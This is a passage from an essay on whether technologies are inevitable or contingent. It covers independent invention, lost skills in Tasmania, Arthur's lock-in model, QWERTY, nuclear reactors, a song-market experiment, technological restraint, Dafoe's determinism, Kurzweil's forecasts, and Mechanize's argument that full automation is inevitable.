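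Australia is hard to reconcile with the view that societies normally develop cities and writing. People lived there for about 50,000 years before Europeans arrived. They managed the land with fire and built elaborate stone channels to trap eels, but they did not build cities, develop writing or smelt metal. Much of the continent is dry and few of its native plants make good crops, so the environment may have prevented these developments.

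### Could the inventions have travelled?

Repeated inventions of a technology count as separate trials only if ideas did not pass between the inventors. Norse sailors reached Newfoundland about a thousand years ago, and Polynesians probably met South Americans by about AD 1200. South American sweet potatoes were growing in Polynesia before Columbus sailed. Both contacts came far too late to explain American farming or writing. Independence is harder to establish within Eurasia and its neighbours. Egyptian writing appeared within a few centuries of Sumerian writing, and the two peoples traded. Carts spread so quickly that archaeologists still debate where they began.

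Sometimes knowing that a technology is possible is enough for someone to reinvent it. By 1821 the Cherokee silversmith Sequoyah had created a set of 86 signs for the syllables of the Cherokee language. He couldn't read English, but he had seen that Europeans communicated by making marks on paper. Some of his signs look like Latin letters but stand for entirely different sounds. If the history of this script were lost, an archaeologist could easily mistake it for a fully independent invention of writing.

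### Losing a technology

A technology can also disappear after its invention. Rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Tasmania's early inhabitants made bone tools and ate a lot of fish, but evidence of both largely disappears from the archaeological record between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. Perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived.

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had been too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, by an average amount *α*, but they vary, and *β* measures the spread. A larger group is more likely to include someone who equals or surpasses the original. The average skill improves only if *N* is greater than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). That requires about 1,700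 people for a skill whose *α* is eight times *β*, and about 4,500 for one whose *α* is nine times *β*. A population of 4,000 could therefore keep the first skill but would gradually lose the second.

The mathematics is sound, but the evidence from Tasmania is ambiguous. Tasmanians may have chosen to give up fish and make fewer bone tools, rather than forgetting how to do these things. Seals and shellfish may have given them more food for the effort, and they may have needed fewer bone tools if they had changed how they dressed.

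In the nineteenth century, an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Inughuit in far north-west Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They managed without them for decades, until Inuit migrants from Baffin Island taught them again in the 1860s. Kayaks remained just as useful throughout, so neither their usefulness nor their earlier invention guaranteed that they would be reinvented within that time.

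### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP on one day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of the same mathematical conjecture. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant of a large table can be calculated quickly. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. This is the usual way of stating that two classes of problems, VP and VNP, are different. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that many experts saw proving this as a prerequisite for settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer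 science.

新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, puts the releases of Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs 3 hours and 47 minutes apart. Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, while OpenAI's has 30 pages and 440,000 lines. Both show that the calculation needs at least *n* raised to a power that grows with *n*, but Anthropic's result is stronger because its power grows roughly as the cube root of log *n*, compared with the fourth root in OpenAI's.

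The methods are harder to tell apart. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases and settles one of them by diagonalisation, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that the two proofs looked similar to him on a first reading, since both compress the problem and then diagonalise. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, the research programme that mathematicians had designed for this question.

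OpenAI probably did not copy Anthropic's proof in under four hours, given the different result and the amount of Lean code. OpenAI says it had its proof by 6 November, though 新智元 notes that OpenAI gave no evidence for this. A company with a finished proof has good reason to publish as soon as a rival does, so the shared release date is weak evidence of when each model found its proof.

The companies were also following each other's work. Anthropic's paper cites a manuscript by OpenAI. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes an earlier pair of announcements, on 26 October, in which both companies said their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another central conjecture about the difficulty of computation. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began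 its successful work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, after its researchers heard rumours that two famous problems had been solved. A rival that hears such a rumour learns that a solution is within reach, as Sequoyah learned from seeing written English that a language could be written down.

Even if no hint passed between the companies this time, their models had presumably learned from much the same published mathematics. Like the parallel replays in the laboratory experiments, they started from nearly identical points. Their results are good evidence that models of this strength could find the proof in late 2026, but they can't show whether mathematicians with a different history would have posed Valiant's question or built such models to answer it.

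### A test that starts in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis means this as a test of whether AI has reached the full range of human abilities, but it would also replay a scientific discovery from a controlled starting point.

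The cutoff year matters a great deal. By 1911 Einstein had already argued that a local observer cannot tell gravity from acceleration, and had calculated that gravity bends light, though his value was half the correct one. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry he would need, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. A system trained on texts up to 1911 would therefore start with Einstein's own first steps, and its task would be much easier than that of a system trained up to 1904. Comparing systems trained up to different years would resemble Blount's experiment with frozen bacteria, and could show when the discovery became likely.

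There is only limited historical evidence on whether others would have found general relativity without Einstein. In November 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert arrived at equations closely related to Einstein's within days of him, but Einstein had lectured on the subject in Hilbert's city that summer. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had developed a different theory of gravity, which was consistent but gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. If history were rerun, physicists might well arrive at something like Nordström's theory first.

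If the system succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, researchers would have a count of the failures, which no list of multiples can provide. But they would have to keep later knowledge out of the training texts, where it can enter through modern prefaces and wrong dates. They would also have to avoid questions that give away the answer. An early program called BACON had this kind of help when it rediscovered Kepler's law relating the planets' distances to their orbital periods, because its programmers supplied only the relevant measurements. And a failure might mean only that too little text survives from before 1911 to train a capable system.

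A team including historians and economists at the University of Zurich has already trained a family of small language models, Ranke-4B, on text written before cut-off dates such as 1913 and 1929. The team wanted to study how people thought at the time. Models this small would be a poor test of whether a machine can match Einstein.

In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues tested whether a simple program could predict discoveries from earlier research. They trained it on the abstracts of materials science papers published before a chosen year, and it learned which words occur in similar contexts. It then ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity, by how closely their names were associated with that use. Materials in its top 50 were about eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to appear in thermoelectric research within the next five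 years. The earlier papers therefore contained clues to what scientists would study next, although those scientists had read the same papers.

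## How technologies become entrenched or are given up

If many people can invent a device, somebody probably will, but others still have to adopt it, often choosing between rival designs. If the best design always won, most reruns of history would end with the same technologies in use. The economist Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how reruns could end differently if a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. For example, makers learn to improve a product that sells well, and a telephone is more useful if more people have one.

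### Arthur's model of adoption

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Suppose a natural preference is worth 4 units, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value for everyone.

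The first buyers follow their preferences. If A is ahead by three adopters, a buyer who prefers B will still choose B, because the preference outweighs the lead. But if A is ahead by five, the same buyer will choose A. Everyone who comes later will also choose A, which widens the lead and locks in the market. (At a lead of exactly four, a buyer who prefers B values both equally, and we can assume they choose B.) According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, lock-in generally requires a lead greater than the preference divided by the gain per adopter. Here the preference is 4 and the gain per adopter is 1, so the lead must be greater than four.

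Until then, each buyer raises or lowers A's lead by one with equal probability. The lead follows a random walk, like complexity in Gould's account, except that this walk ends permanently when either technology is five ahead, which takes 25 buyers on average. If A is ahead by *x*, its chance of winning is (*x* + 5)/10. The first buyer therefore moves A's chance from 50% to either 60% or 40%, and if the first three all prefer A, it rises to 80%. The thousandth buyer almost certainly has no influence on which technology wins, because the walk has almost certainly ended by then.

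*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, attributes the order in which adopters arrive to "historical small events". These are events too small for an observer to have included in a description of the market, and they need not be truly random. Somebody who knew every cost and preference could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one.

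The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose that the buyers who prefer B value it 8 units more than A, instead of 4, and everything else stays the same. If everyone ended up with the same technology, the average buyer would be 2 units better off with B. But A will still win if it gets ahead by nine before B gets ahead by five, which has a 5 in 14 chance of happening, or about 36%.

A bad outcome can occur even without chance events. Suppose all buyers are alike and choose between two technologies, A and B. A is worth 10 units plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 8 plus 2 for each. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second buyer, and the same happens with each later buyer. The 101st buyer gets 110 units from A, but would have got 208 from B if everyone before had chosen B. A wins every time this market is replayed, so its success is inevitable,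 even though buyers would have been better off with B.

These results depend on increasing returns, which not all technologies have. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites. If both technologies become less attractive with use, buyers turn to whichever is behind, and the two end up sharing the market equally in every run. They may also share it if the benefits of adoption level off before either has a large enough lead.

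A small subsidy for B could change the result early on. But once A is ahead by 100, even a buyer who prefers B would need a subsidy of more than 96 units to choose it. Arthur compares this to driving on one side of the road, where no driver gains by changing sides alone. A society may still be able to change a choice that is locked in for individuals, because a government can move everyone at once. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right on a single morning in September 1967.

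### Did QWERTY win by accident?

The best-known supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who was by David's count the fifty-second person to invent a typewriter. In Sholes's machine, metal typebars swung up to strike the paper from below. They could jam if the typist pressed keys in quick succession, and the typist couldn't see the damage without lifting the carriage. Sholes spent about six years improving the machine, rearranging its alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to make jams rarer. *The Myth of the Superiority of the Dvorak Keyboard* (Spencer, 1999) rejects the popular story that he was trying to slow typists down. After Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, its mechanics made some final changes, including putting every letter of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row so that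 salesmen could type the name quickly.

QWERTY's early lead was very small, with only about 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no typebars, so they did not need QWERTY. Several used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row, DHIATENSOR, had enough letters to spell more than 70% of English words. But when touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, its inventors designed it for Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typist who learned QWERTY could work in more offices, and an office that bought QWERTY machines could hire from more typists. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

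David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His main evidence was the keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. In US Navy experiments during the 1940s, typists who switched to it supposedly became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. It objected that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the result, had reportedly run the Navy's tests himself. In the 1950s, Earle Strong ran another test for the US government (*Dvorak keyboard layout*). His typists needed 100 hours of training on the Dvorak keyboard just to regain their old speed. He then gave further training to them and to equally good QWERTY typists, and found no advantage for Dvorak. Strong retrained only ten typists, so he could have missed a small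 advantage, but one big enough to repay the cost of retraining in ten days should have been obvious. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that research up to the 1970s also found little or no advantage.

This evidence undermines the claim that QWERTY was a costly mistake, but it doesn't show that QWERTY was bound to win. If several keyboards are about equally good, their quality can't explain which one people use, and early events matter more. Gould made QWERTY an example of contingency in a 1987 essay. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for fixing two misconceptions about the keyboard in many people's minds. Kay had argued in 2013 that QWERTY would win every rerun of history because it suited the early typebar machines so well. That is plausible if the rerun starts with Remington selling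 Sholes's machine. It is less convincing if the rerun starts earlier, since Thomas Edison had patented a printing device without typebars in 1872, and something like it might have reached offices first.

Liebowitz and Margolis make a broader objection in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They accept that the past influences the future, but doubt that markets often stay stuck with bad choices, because if a much better keyboard existed, somebody could make money by helping people switch to it. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) supports this view with a 2009 study by the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, in which participants in laboratory markets never got stuck with an inferior product. However, unlike typists, these participants had not spent months learning to use the product they already had.

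Railways show that people can undo even an expensive choice if they gain enough. *Path Dependence* explains that a railway benefits from having the same track gauge (the distance between the rails) as the lines it connects with. Most railways in the American South had rails five feet apart, slightly wider than those in the North. In 1886 they agreed on a date and moved one rail inward along more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. But they were joining the majority, and it would have been much harder to persuade the majority to switch to a slightly better gauge.

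### Why most reactors use ordinary water

Most nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Other designs use gas or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan published the standard account of why they did not.

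The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose light water. In the 1950s the American government was in a hurry to build a civilian power station, partly for Cold War prestige, and the Navy's design was the most advanced available. The government then helped to finance light-water reactors in Europe, and in the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold them at fixed prices, often at a loss, to win customers. Each new plant gave engineers more experience with light water. By 1969, when France gave up its own gas-cooled design, other designs had little prospect of catching up. Success in submarines had given light-water reactors a decisive advantage in civilian power, much as adaptation to acetate prepared the bacteria for citrate.

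In Cowan's account, as in Arthur's model, early adoption led to improvement, which led to more adoption. But the buyers were a few governments and large companies with their own plans, and the US Navy's decision was not a small event. The Navy also had good reasons for choosing the reactor, but they concerned its use in submarines rather than power stations.

Cowan thought that another design might have turned out better with the same amount of development. Gas-cooled reactors can run hotter than light-water reactors and so turn more of their heat into electricity. Britain persisted with them, but its Dungeness B station took about 18 years from the start of construction to produce any electricity. That delay doesn't settle which design was better either, because Britain had far less experience to draw on than the builders of light-water reactors. When a technology improves with use, its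 present quality is poor evidence of how good its rivals could have become.

A technology that loses in one market can improve in another. Steam, electric and petrol cars competed in the 1890s, and Arthur traces petrol's decisive lead in North America to a couple of temporarily better designs between 1896 and 1898. Electric cars were rare for most of the next century. Then demand for laptops and mobile phones led companies to develop much better batteries, and in 2024 more than a fifth of the new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids. Petrol cars still outsell them, but by a shrinking margin.

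### A replay with songs

Nobody can rerun the 1890s to see which keyboard or engine would win next time, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts reran a small market many times in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked.

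Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The team used each song's popularity among these participants, who chose independently, as a measure of its quality. The team randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The design is a parallel replay, like Lenski's experiment with 12 populations of bacteria.

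Different songs became hits in different worlds. In all eight, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. The same song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between groups of independent listeners. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

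The team ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore. This change made success more unequal and less predictable.

The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A record company could have used the independent ratings to rule out some failures, but not to pick the winner reliably.

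*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, swapped the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but some of the very best songs eventually recovered. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with a rather different group of participants.

The experiments are the best direct evidence that social processes can turn out differently from the same start, but they don't test Arthur's model exactly. A song doesn't improve when more people download it, and nobody had to give up one song to get another. The experiments are closer to an urn that David describes. The urn starts with one red and one white ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle at any value from 0 to 100%. The result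 is path dependent, meaning it depends on the order of earlier events, but neither colour has to take over. Salganik and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to the influence of other people.

### Human cloning and nuclear power

Societies sometimes choose not to use a technology that they could use. How much we can learn from such restraint about other technologies depends on whether people had good substitutes, how much they gave up and how long they have gone without the technology.

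Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human in the three decades since. Dozens of countries prohibit human cloning, although the United States has no federal ban. The technical obstacles have shrunk. In 2013 researchers in Oregon made human stem cells from cloned embryos, and in 2018 a Chinese team announced the birth of two cloned monkeys. But the Chinese team implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get them, and few doctors would accept such a failure rate in people.

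Human cloning has very good substitutes. People who can't conceive can use IVF, donated eggs or sperm, or adoption, and researchers have been able to make stem cells matched to a patient without embryos since 2007. A country also loses little by forgoing cloning. If it cloned its best scientists, it would have to wait decades for the clones to grow up, and they might not become scientists. Even so, bans and medical norms have probably made some difference. Companies clone pet dogs for around 50,000 dollars each, which suggests that some people would pay for a cloned child.

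Cloning therefore shows that something technically feasible can go undone for decades, but not that countries would give up anything they badly wanted. The restraint may also be fragile. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against it, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

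Giving up nuclear power is a greater sacrifice. In the 1980s the US Office of Technology Assessment called nuclear power an option that no American electric utility would seriously consider, and examined demand growth, costs, regulation and public acceptance. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* points out that orders for new American plants had dried up five years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for the industry's decline. It also cites two critics, Bupp and Derian, who blamed the decline largely on the industry's focus on light water reactors. If utilities stopped ordering mainly because reactors had become a bad investment, the decline was due more to weak demand than to restraint.

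Austria is a clearer case. It had finished building a nuclear plant when voters narrowly rejected it in 1978, and the plant has never operated. Austria had an excellent substitute in hydropower, which supplies most of its electricity. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, and had coal, gas, wind and solar power to use instead. This had drawbacks, including higher carbon dioxide emissions than if Germany had closed coal plants first. But France, which gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, did not gain a decisive advantage over Germany.

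Austria has gone without nuclear power for nearly half a century, but other countries have changed their minds. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and began restarting them in 2015. Belgium repealed its planned phase-out in 2025. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had closed for economic reasons, but in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy its electricity so that the owner could reopen it. A country can give up nuclear power for decades and still return to it when demand rises or the alternatives become less attractive.

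### Does competition take the choice away?

These cases might only show that people can refuse technologies that don't matter much. Technological determinism is the view that human choices hardly alter how technology develops or how it shapes society. The political scientist Allan Dafoe observed in 2015 that scholars use the term mainly to dismiss other people's views. He defended a version of determinism that he called military-economic adaptationism, which has a definite mechanism.

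Technologies become entrenched through a process that resembles natural selection. Societies differ in which technologies they use and how they organise themselves around them. Some of these differences make a society richer or stronger in war. Stronger societies conquer or displace weaker ones, and others copy them to avoid the same fate. Over time, powerful technologies spread, even if most people would have preferred a world without them. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the result is not good merely because it was selected for power.

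In early nineteenth-century New Zealand, Māori tribes that had acquired many muskets from European traders raided those that had few, killing or enslaving thousands of people. The remaining tribes hurried to buy muskets, often by diverting much of their labour to preparing flax for sale. Within about twenty years, muskets had spread through most of the country. A tribe that refused them was likely to be defeated, so refusals did little to stop the spread.

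Individual choices may make little difference to whether a technology is adopted. Suppose 20 countries could each develop a powerful weapon, and each independently has a 90% chance of abstaining. The chance that all of them abstain is only 12%, and it rises to just 14% if one country renounces the weapon for good. After the first adoption, the technology will spread only if the adopter puts the others under pressure. A tribe with muskets threatened every tribe nearby, but a fertility doctor who cloned a child would not force any other doctor to do the same.

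Dafoe also thought that determinism looks more convincing on a larger scale. Historians who study one factory or laboratory see people arguing over designs and making real choices. Over centuries and continents, many of these choices cancel out or are eliminated by competition. Both descriptions can be correct, just as the mutations in Lenski's bacteria differed between flasks while fitness rose in all of them. Competition may have made it very likely that industrial countries would build railways, but it had little effect on how far apart they set the rails.

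The mechanism weakens when a technology adds little power or has a good substitute. The United States, for example, had the expertise to build nuclear reactors for both power plants and submarines. Its utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s because they could burn coal or gas instead, but the Navy kept building nuclear submarines because no other engine would let a submarine stay submerged for months.

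Rivals can also agree to abstain together, which removes the fear of falling behind. Such an agreement requires that each can check the others are complying, and it is easier with only a few rivals. The agreement makes the probabilities in the arithmetic above depend on one another, so one country's decision can have much more influence than it would if each chose separately.

Selection for power also takes time. A theory about long-run outcomes is hard to refute with a case of restraint that is still going on, because a defender can always reply that competition has not caught up with it yet. The theory also risks becoming circular if the only evidence that a technology was powerful is that it spread. To test it fairly, researchers would have to judge a technology's military or economic value in advance, then see whether societies under more competitive pressure adopted it sooner.

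Japan comes close to such a test, because the military pressure on it changed so much. In the late sixteenth century, warring lords armed their troops with tens of thousands of guns. After the Tokugawa family unified the country in the early seventeenth century, it controlled gunmaking closely and restricted contact with foreigners. The Japanese kept some guns, but for more than two hundred years they made few and hardly improved them. They lost little by this, because they had no serious enemy at home or abroad. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand trade, and within twenty-five years Japan had a conscript army with modern rifles.

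## Forecasts that treat advanced AI as inevitable

In Dafoe's version of determinism, powerful technologies spread because societies compete. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has a broader theory, which puts living things and computers on a single curve leading to machines more intelligent than people. Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution uses the best methods from one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. DNA gave life a way to record what worked. Brains and hands later allowed humans to make tools, then use those tools to make better ones. Kurzweil sees technology as a faster continuation of biological evolution.

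Kurzweil estimated that the pace of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This would lead to the technological singularity, when change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) divides history into six epochs, ending with "The Universe Wakes Up". The idea resembles Teilhard's Omega Point, but Kurzweil's mechanism is more believable than radial energy, since engineers do use computers to design better computers.

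Kurzweil's best evidence also concerns computers. He compared the speed per dollar of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, and every year by 2001, through five successive kinds of hardware. But a century of data on computers can't show that life has followed the same curve for billions of years. For that claim, he relied on lists of milestones, such as the first cells, the first mammals, writing and the internet. The gaps between these milestones get shorter toward the present.

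### How a list of milestones can produce the curve

The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) shows that the way people choose events for such lists can create this pattern by itself. Someone who wants a timeline to cover all of history and still have room for recent events might use a logarithmic scale, which spaces 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago equally. If they choose one event for each of these dates, the gaps between events are 90, 900 and 9,000 years. In general, if each event is *r* times as old as the next one, the gap between them is (*r* − 1) times the age of the more recent event, so the gaps shrink towards the present whatever the events are. A scholar in 1600 could have made the same kind of list and found that history was speeding up towards 1600.

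Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) extended the line on Kurzweil's chart and found that the singularity should be about to happen, not 40 years away. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, objected that extending a line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes is invalid, and that the chart shows only past acceleration. He was right about the extension, but if choosing which events to plot can produce the line, the chart is also weak evidence of acceleration.

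Much of the data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who became one of Kurzweil's main critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he grouped 302 events from 15 lists into 28 milestones. One list had no dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Modis also suggests that the acceleration may be an illusion, because people remember fewer events from the distant past. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007) raises a similar doubt in *2006*, a survey of AI's history and prospects. He notes that history seems to converge on about 2040, but that past events may always seem to have been accelerating.

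Modis still uses milestones to make forecasts. He assumes that they are all equally important, and defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by a gap of five years therefore counts as bringing ten times as much change as one followed by a gap of 50 years. This builds the acceleration into the definition, because any list crowded with recent events will show rapid recent change.

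The forecasts have done badly. An exponential curve fitted to the 28 milestones put the next one in 2009, four more by 2021, and then one every six days in 2022. Modis preferred an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. It put the next milestone in 2033. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone, 14 years later than the exponential forecast and ten years earlier than the S-curve forecast. The paper's new list, which includes 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and Modis edited, puts the next one at about 2050.

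Modis is right that exponential growth can't continue forever, but early data can't show where it will stop. When growth has reached 1% of its ceiling, an S-curve and an exponential curve differ by only about 1%. Modis also thought that internet use in the United States had levelled off at 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that it is now about 92% and still rising.

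A forecast can be right even if the law behind it is doubtful. In 2006 Kurzweil expected scientists to work out within about 20 years how the brain's several hundred regions operate, and to apply what they learned to computers. Neuroscientists are still far from that, but AI systems now write software and prove theorems, largely because companies trained them on enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil had said that the brain was not the only possible source of ideas for AI. He was right to expect powerful AI, but it did not depend on the research he emphasised most.

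### Necessary or only probable?

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". They distinguish strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, who think this is inevitable, from weak ones, such as Bostrom, who think it is probable. Bostrom argued in 2009 that a transformation beyond present humanity depends on technological progress continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both were likely but neither was guaranteed. For example, if each had a 90% chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be 81%.

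Fisher and Severini suspect that weak forecasts often depend on strong ones. In 2014 Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning but relied on surveys of AI experts, many of whom may have absorbed Kurzweil's ideas. People who took the subject seriously were also more likely to answer. These doubts about the surveys are reasonable, but Fisher and Severini go too far when they argue that anyone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) must assume that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Someone could also expect AGI soon because they think existing systems are already close.

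Forecasts have changed a great deal in a short time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. Between the two, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. By early 2026, the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and from models based on computing power were in the 2030s. Forecasters can reasonably change their minds in response to new evidence, but shifts this large do not suggest that they are deriving their dates from a fixed law.

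### The argument from Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil defend the strong position with history instead of a curve. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay the water. Their argument has six main steps:

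1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, which limits the order in which they can appear.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly, and often several people make the same invention independently.
3. Isolated societies develop similar technologies, much as vertebrates and octopuses both evolved camera eyes, so there is often only one efficient solution to a problem.
4. Attempts to stop a technology fail if it offers large, quick advantages that nothing else can provide.
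5. AI that replaces workers completely will offer such advantages, because it will not need a person's time for every task.
6. Somebody will therefore build it, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others.

The essay adds that full automation would be good because it could bring great wealth and longer lives, but it gives much less argument for this separate claim. It ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. The company gains if engineers believe that refusing to help would make no difference, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

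Luke Drago, who criticizes the essay in *Technocalvinism*, also has a commercial interest, because his company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI for individual users. He argues that people can steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. He also thinks the job advertisement undermines the essay, since nobody needs to recruit people for something that will happen anyway. But Barnett and colleagues claim only that automation will come eventually, so hiring people to make it come sooner is consistent with their claim.

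### Do the premises hold?

The first step is true, but it shows only what an invention needs, not that anyone will make it. In one of the essay's examples, nobody could invent the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. Europeans were wearing spectacles by about 1300, yet the first known telescopes date from 1608. Early lenses may have been too poor for telescopes, but three centuries is a long delay if inventions are supposed to follow quickly from their prerequisites.

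Barnett and colleagues support the second step with famous cases of independent invention, which leave out the inventions that nobody made. One example is the jet engine. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their engines within about a month of each other in 1937. But Whittle had applied for a patent in 1930 and let it lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the £5 renewal fee and the British government wouldn't pay it. With more support, he might have built the engine years earlier.

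Their example from AI is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate that enough computing power for such a model became available only around 2020. Drago replies that the people involved made some unusual choices. Google published the transformer, the design behind most language models, when it could have kept it secret, and donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit. Without these decisions, progress might have been slower, but other researchers might have found a similar design.

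The third step depends on a selective comparison. Barnett and colleagues list irrigation, street grids, currency and the concept of zero among the things the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common. They also say that separate civilisations developed the wheel, but people in the Americas used it only for small figures. Drago concludes that either societies can choose which technologies to develop, or they don't always find the best one. He also mentions a geared astronomical calculator that Greeks built in the second century BC. Nobody is known to have built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. A determinist could answer that all societies eventually develop the same technologies, but without a time limit, no missing invention could be evidence against that claim.

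The example of camera eyes also gives the essay's argument little support. These eyes evolved less independently than the essay claims, because both lineages inherited some of the same eye-making genes. Convergence is also evidence only about what has happened repeatedly, and no society has yet automated all its work.

For the fourth step, the essay describes failed attempts to control technology. Catholic rulers could not stop Protestants from using the printing press, Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from reaching other countries, and the United States gave up its restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear power and human cloning as exceptions because nuclear power has substitutes and cloning would take decades to bring any advantage. These explanations are plausible, but Drago objects that people could explain away any exception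 this way afterwards. Dafoe's theory has the same weakness.

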